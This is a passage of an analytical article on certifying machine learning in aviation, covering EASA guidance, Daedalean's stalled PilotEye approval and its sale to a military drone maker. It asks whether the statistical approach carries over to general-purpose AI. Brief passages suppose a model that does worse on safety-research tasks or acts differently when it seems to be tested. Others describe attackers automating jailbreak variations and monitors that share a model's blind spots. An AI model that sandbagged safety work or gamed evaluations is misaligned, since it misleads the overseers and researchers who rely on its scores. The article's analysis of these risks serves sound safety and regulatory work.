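Only the top row covers techniques such as heat maps, for which EASA refers developers to the second CoDANN report. The other six objectives deal with confidence, monitoring and recording. Van Dijk had similarly told Head in 2019 that a network must be able to recognise that it has "no idea" what it is seeing.

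The recording requirements are the most useful part for accident investigators. An airborne system needs a crash-resistant memory that holds enough data to reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and the system's interactions with the crew. With the recorded images and the frozen weights, investigators could rerun the network and test what caused an error. An explanation is useful at this stage even if it doesn't bound any error rate, because the failure has already happened.

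How much explanation pilots need depends on how much the system does. At Level 1A, where the system only adds to what a person perceives, EASA asks for no special explanations in flight. EASA's example is a visual traffic display like Daedalean's. At Level 1B, where a system might recommend a diversion airport, the pilot needs the system's reasons in order to judge its advice.

EASA's proposed third edition of its guidance (EASA, 2026), open for comment until August 12, extends to advanced automation, where the human user may be remote or absent. When nobody is on board to read an explanation, more must depend on developers, monitors and recordings. In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA describes explainability as the information people need to understand a system's function, limits, assumptions and outputs, at a level that suits the context. This description puts less emphasis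 on the network's inner workings. *Towards certifiable AI in aviation* (2024), a survey, is more demanding and calls for a "thorough and explainable understanding" of the AI methods used to operate an aircraft.

Legal requirements may also oblige a developer to provide explanations, even when test results are excellent. In Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, EASA proposes detailed specifications in response to the European Union's AI Act. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the main elements of the framework. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* sets out the Act's articles on transparency and human oversight alongside EASA's own objectives.

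Some of these demands have little to do with error rates. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024) defends a right to an explanation of life-changing decisions, such as the rejection of a job applicant. Its example of a bad explanation is that neuron 164 sent a signal to neuron 167, and someone else got the job. That explanation could be accurate and still give the applicant no reason to accept or challenge the decision, and an average error rate would not give one either.

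### When explanations do harm

Bad explanations may be worse than none. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) argue that current methods can create an illusion of accountability while the real reasons for a decision go unexamined. They analyse how this could happen but do not measure how often it does. The experiments by Adebayo and colleagues provide firmer evidence for one part of the problem, because some of the methods they tested produced pictures that barely depended on what the network had learned.

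In a cockpit, the danger is that an explanation leads pilots to trust a system more than they should. EASA warns that a good explanation will sometimes have to reduce a pilot's trust, for example by reporting a malfunction. The hazard analysis of Daedalean's traffic detector assumes that pilots stay as alert to other aircraft as they would be without it. If a convincing explanation on the display leads them to look out of the window less, it weakens a safeguard that the system's safety case depends on.

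## What has happened since, and does the case carry over to other AI?

Regulators took up Daedalean's method much faster than they have approved anything built with it. EASA's first guidance on machine learning, issued in December 2021, describes the W-shaped process and, according to Avionics News (2023), requires applicants to comply with it. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* confirms that EASA also drew on both joint reports, so Daedalean's claim that its work "partly led" to the document is fair. But only an approved product would show that applicants can satisfy such guidance, and Daedalean expected to supply the first one.

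### PilotEye and the missed dates

In December 2021 the avionics maker Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval of PilotEye, a traffic detector that uses Daedalean's networks, with EASA reviewing the application in parallel. Avidyne needs a supplemental type certificate, which permits a modification to an existing aircraft model. In April 2022 the FAA raised an issue paper and EASA raised a certification review item, which are documents where an agency and an applicant settle how to handle a feature that existing rules do not cover.

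Daedalean's roadmap, *Robust & Safe*, scheduled certification of traffic detection and advisory landing guidance for 2023, and of an emergency landing system for 2024. In 2023, Van Dijk told TechRadar that he still expected a certificate that year, and he forecast about a hundred installations in each of the first two years. The date then moved to the end of 2024 or early 2025, Warwick reported in *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use*. In a 2025 article that Future Transport News republished, Daedalean said it saw "no substantive reason" why it could not complete the last two of four audits within several months.

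The most recent detailed account is *Daedalean PilotEye*, published in late 2025 by AOPA, the American pilots' association. It reported that PilotEye had passed two audits, that the third was to start that summer, and that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aircraft. As of early December 2026, five years after the application, there is no public record of an approval.

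The delay is weak evidence of whether the method works. Bas Gouverneur, Daedalean's chief executive at the time, told AOPA that nobody had tried the new concepts in practice before PilotEye, and that the two regulators were watching each other's progress to stay aligned. Those circumstances would slow a sound application as well as a weak one. The order of the audits is more informative. The second covers requirements and design, and in the FAA's usual sequence the third covers verification. The two audits PilotEye is known to have passed therefore came before the stage at which regulators judge the statistical evidence.

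### The sale to Destinus

The drone developer Destinus agreed to buy Daedalean in August 2025 and completed the purchase in January 2026 for 180 million Swiss francs, about $225 million. AIN's *Drone Developer Destinus Acquires AI Pioneer Daedalean* (2025) had reported that the deal was a mix of cash and stock. Destinus (2026) promised to continue the civil work, but its announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *Destinus Completes Acquisition of Daedalean*, also lists navigation without satellite signals in contested areas, target-seeking for interceptors and cruise missiles, one-way attack drones, and swarms. Gouverneur became the group's chief military program officer.

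As an independent company, Daedalean had little to sell in civil aviation without a certificate. Missiles do not need civil certification, so its new owner, Destinus, can earn money from the same technology while PilotEye remains uncertified. That may weaken the commercial reason to finish certification, although Destinus has not said it will stop.

### Where the rules stand

The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, affects aviation through EASA. Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and Article 108 identifies the aviation domains concerned. EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0742 is meant to turn those requirements into aviation rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the task's terms of reference.

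The agency's first proposal under this task, published in November 2025, contains a general framework. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would write that framework into the regulations for each domain. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA was still working on this step. The latest draft of EASA's concept paper has widened its technical scope to include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, and symbolic AI.

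The industry standard is late too. SAE and EUROCAE are jointly writing ED-324, which SAE calls ARP6983, to do for learned components roughly what DO-178C does for ordinary software. In August 2025 they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's web page, lists it as a draft with a target date of December 31, 2026, and gives a target of June 2027 for several supporting documents.

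The FAA decides case by case. Its *Q1 2026 Small Airplane Issues List* (2026) tells applicants who plan to use machine learning to coordinate with the agency's policy division and warns that they may need an issue paper, as PilotEye did. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a research report from June, still finds uncertainty about how to certify such systems confidently. But its research ended in September 2024, so it may not reflect what regulators have since learned from PilotEye.

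### What Daedalean said about other AI

Gouverneur told AOPA that the framework developed with EASA is "universal" and applies to any machine-learning process. This was also a sales pitch, since he was talking about industries that might hire Daedalean to guide them through certification. His claim is reasonable for the paperwork, because any developer can record where its data came from, set its targets before training and keep a separate test set. The guarantee that this paperwork supports carries over much less easily, because it depends on conditions that Daedalean chose its products to meet.

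The company said very little about AI in general. In a 2025 article in Future Transport News, it responded to forecasts of society's downfall by recalling the Luddites, who smashed power looms, and described machine learning as "basically, numbers". Beyond that, van Dijk and his staff appear to have said nothing publicly about catastrophic risk or about alignment, which means getting general-purpose models to do what people intend. Anyone who applies Daedalean's case to such models is drawing their own inference.

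### A runway detector and a general-purpose model

A runway detector does one task, and a trained person can label an image for it in about 20 seconds. Labelling the 38,000 images needed for a margin of one percentage point therefore takes about 210 hours. A general-purpose model may write code in one conversation and interpret a contract in the next, so a single error rate would not mean much. A developer can measure the error rate for one use, but long tasks take a long time to mark. If an expert needs a day to check each answer, 38,000 answers take about 170 working years. Checking 380 answers would take under two years, but the margin would be ten percentage points.

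Freezing the model carries over best, since developers can fix a language model's weights just as Daedalean fixes a detector's. The FAA also distinguishes fixed systems from adaptive ones. Its list has a separate entry for autopilots that adapt in flight, which it calls non-deterministic. But fixed weights guarantee less about how a language model will behave. Many services pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. And when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, the files it has changed and the messages it has sent become part of its next input. A stored test set therefore cannot include situations that a new version of the model will create for itself.

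The landing system's operating domain could be stated in one sentence, with limits on sun angle, visibility and distance from the runway. Users decide what a general-purpose model is for. A developer can forbid some uses in its terms, but users can still send the forbidden inputs. Sorting inputs into obvious categories, such as medicine or law, also misses some of what affects the output. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which small changes to the formatting of a harmful request, which did not alter its meaning, switched leading language models between refusing and complying in 5 to 20 percent of cases. Developers would be unlikely to list formatting as an operating condition, just as Daedalean had not listed rivers with two bridges.

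The stated purpose of a task could matter in the same way. Suppose a model completes 16 percent of hard coding tasks, but only 10 percent of equally hard ones described as safety research. If one task in a hundred is safety research, the model would score 15.94 percent overall on a test set that matches real use perfectly, which looks the same as 16. The statistics would be correct, but people doing safety research would still get a model that performs more than a third worse than its score.

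Comparing matched tasks would reveal such a gap, but only if somebody suspected it and ran the comparison. A model might also perform differently when the work looks like a test, which is of little concern with a runway detector. A certifier would have to rule out that difference before trusting any test score.

Hostile users break the statistics in a different way. Hoeffding's inequality applies to inputs that arrive by chance, but attackers choose theirs deliberately. If a model gives dangerous instructions in response to one ordinary prompt in a million, its measured error is tiny, yet an attacker can use a program to try thousands of variations. Once one works, the attacker can publish it, and the failure rate may be close to 100 percent for everyone who copies it. Aircraft also face deliberate interference, such as the jamming of satellite navigation, but nobody alters the landscape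 to fool a private pilot's landing camera. Even Daedalean's own technology loses part of its statistical argument when it moves from civil flying to war. A target-seeking network in one of Destinus's interceptors has a narrow task and could be frozen, but the other side has every reason to make its drones look unlike the training images.

A pilot or a satellite receiver can check Daedalean's network independently, so the company never relied on the network alone. Some uses of general-purpose models have a check of similar quality. If a model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small conventional program can verify every step, however the model found it. Most uses have no such check. Developers often monitor a model with other models, which may share its blind spots. Human reviewers are independent but slow, and they may come to trust a system that is usually right.

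The last condition is a regulator that can refuse approval. PilotEye has no public approval after five years, and aircraft owners cannot simply install it in the meantime. This has been costly for Daedalean, but the public does not bear the risk while the evidence is incomplete. AI law is weaker. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to pass a conformity assessment before sale, but Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Ebers, who finds that providers largely certify themselves. The Act places further duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. As of early 2026, the US Congress had passed no binding AI law. A developer that does not have to convince anyone before release can skip any of the earlier conditions.

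### Statistical certification under AI law

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, want to bring aviation's approach into AI regulation. They point out that the major AI laws and frameworks require risk to be acceptable but don't give a number for it. They propose that a public authority first set the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. The developer would then have to show, by sampling, that the system stays below that rate. An outside body could repeat the test without seeing the model's weights, and the developer would have to renew the certificate whenever it materially changed the system.

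The first stage is the better half of the proposal. Somebody always decides how much failure is tolerable, and at present the developer often does so in private. If that limit were published, people could criticise it before the product went on sale, and the developer would find it hard to explain away a failed retest. These benefits don't depend on a particular statistical tool.

The second stage has serious problems. It uses a method called RoMA, which makes many slightly disturbed copies of an input that the network classifies correctly. For each copy, RoMA records the network's highest confidence in any wrong answer. It then fits a normal curve to these values and uses the curve to calculate how often a disturbance would produce an error. An extension, gRoMA, repeats this for many inputs of the same kind, averages the results and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

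The method starts from correct answers and measures how easily small disturbances overturn them, not how often the network is wrong to begin with. In Levy and Perl's example, the camera of an emergency braking system has to detect pedestrians. A network that missed half of them could still get an excellent score if its detections of the other half were stable. The score is useful, but it is not the "true failure rate" that the proposal is supposed to bound.

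The example uses aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. Levy and Perl write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate the required sample size in advance. For a margin of one in a billion at 99 percent confidence, that size is ln(100)/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or about 2.3 billion billion images. A computer processing a million images a second would need about 73,000 years. A developer can use the normal curve to estimate very small rates from fewer samples, but only by assuming that extreme cases follow the same pattern as ordinary ones. That assumption was also the weak point in the FAA landing study.

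The evidence for RoMA comes from failure rates much higher than the braking target. In one check on a language model, RoMA estimated that 94.44 percent of answers would survive typing errors, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61 percent. Those figures are very close for a failure rate of about 5 percent, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times the braking target. The data in such tests also often failed the check for a normal curve, and Levy and Perl accept that no formal guarantee is possible in that case. They present the braking system as a proof of concept and leave certification of a real one to future work.

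Aviation sets its one-in-a-billion figure for functions of the aircraft and, as van Dijk reminded his critics, does not require a measured failure rate for the software inside. Levy and Perl are therefore mistaken to take the figure as proof that regulators can verify such thresholds for highly complex systems. A law that required AI to demonstrate that rate by sampling alone would be stricter than any requirement aviation has placed on software. Levy and Perl also say that no commercial aircraft has crashed because of a failure in software certified under DO-178. The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 fit that claim only if "failure" is read narrowly, because the flight-control software met its requirements but the requirements were dangerous. Requirements are also the hardest part of the process to write for a general-purpose model.

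Sampling becomes practical when the acceptable error rate is a few percent and the inputs are not chosen by an opponent. A regulator would need about 23,000 labelled scans to measure the error rate of a program that sorts medical scans to within one percentage point, at 99 percent confidence. The scans would have to come from many hospitals, for the same reason that Daedalean's images should have come from more than 14 airports. The method is much less useful for a public chatbot, because Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks and inputs from outside the certified range, and a public chatbot receives both every day.
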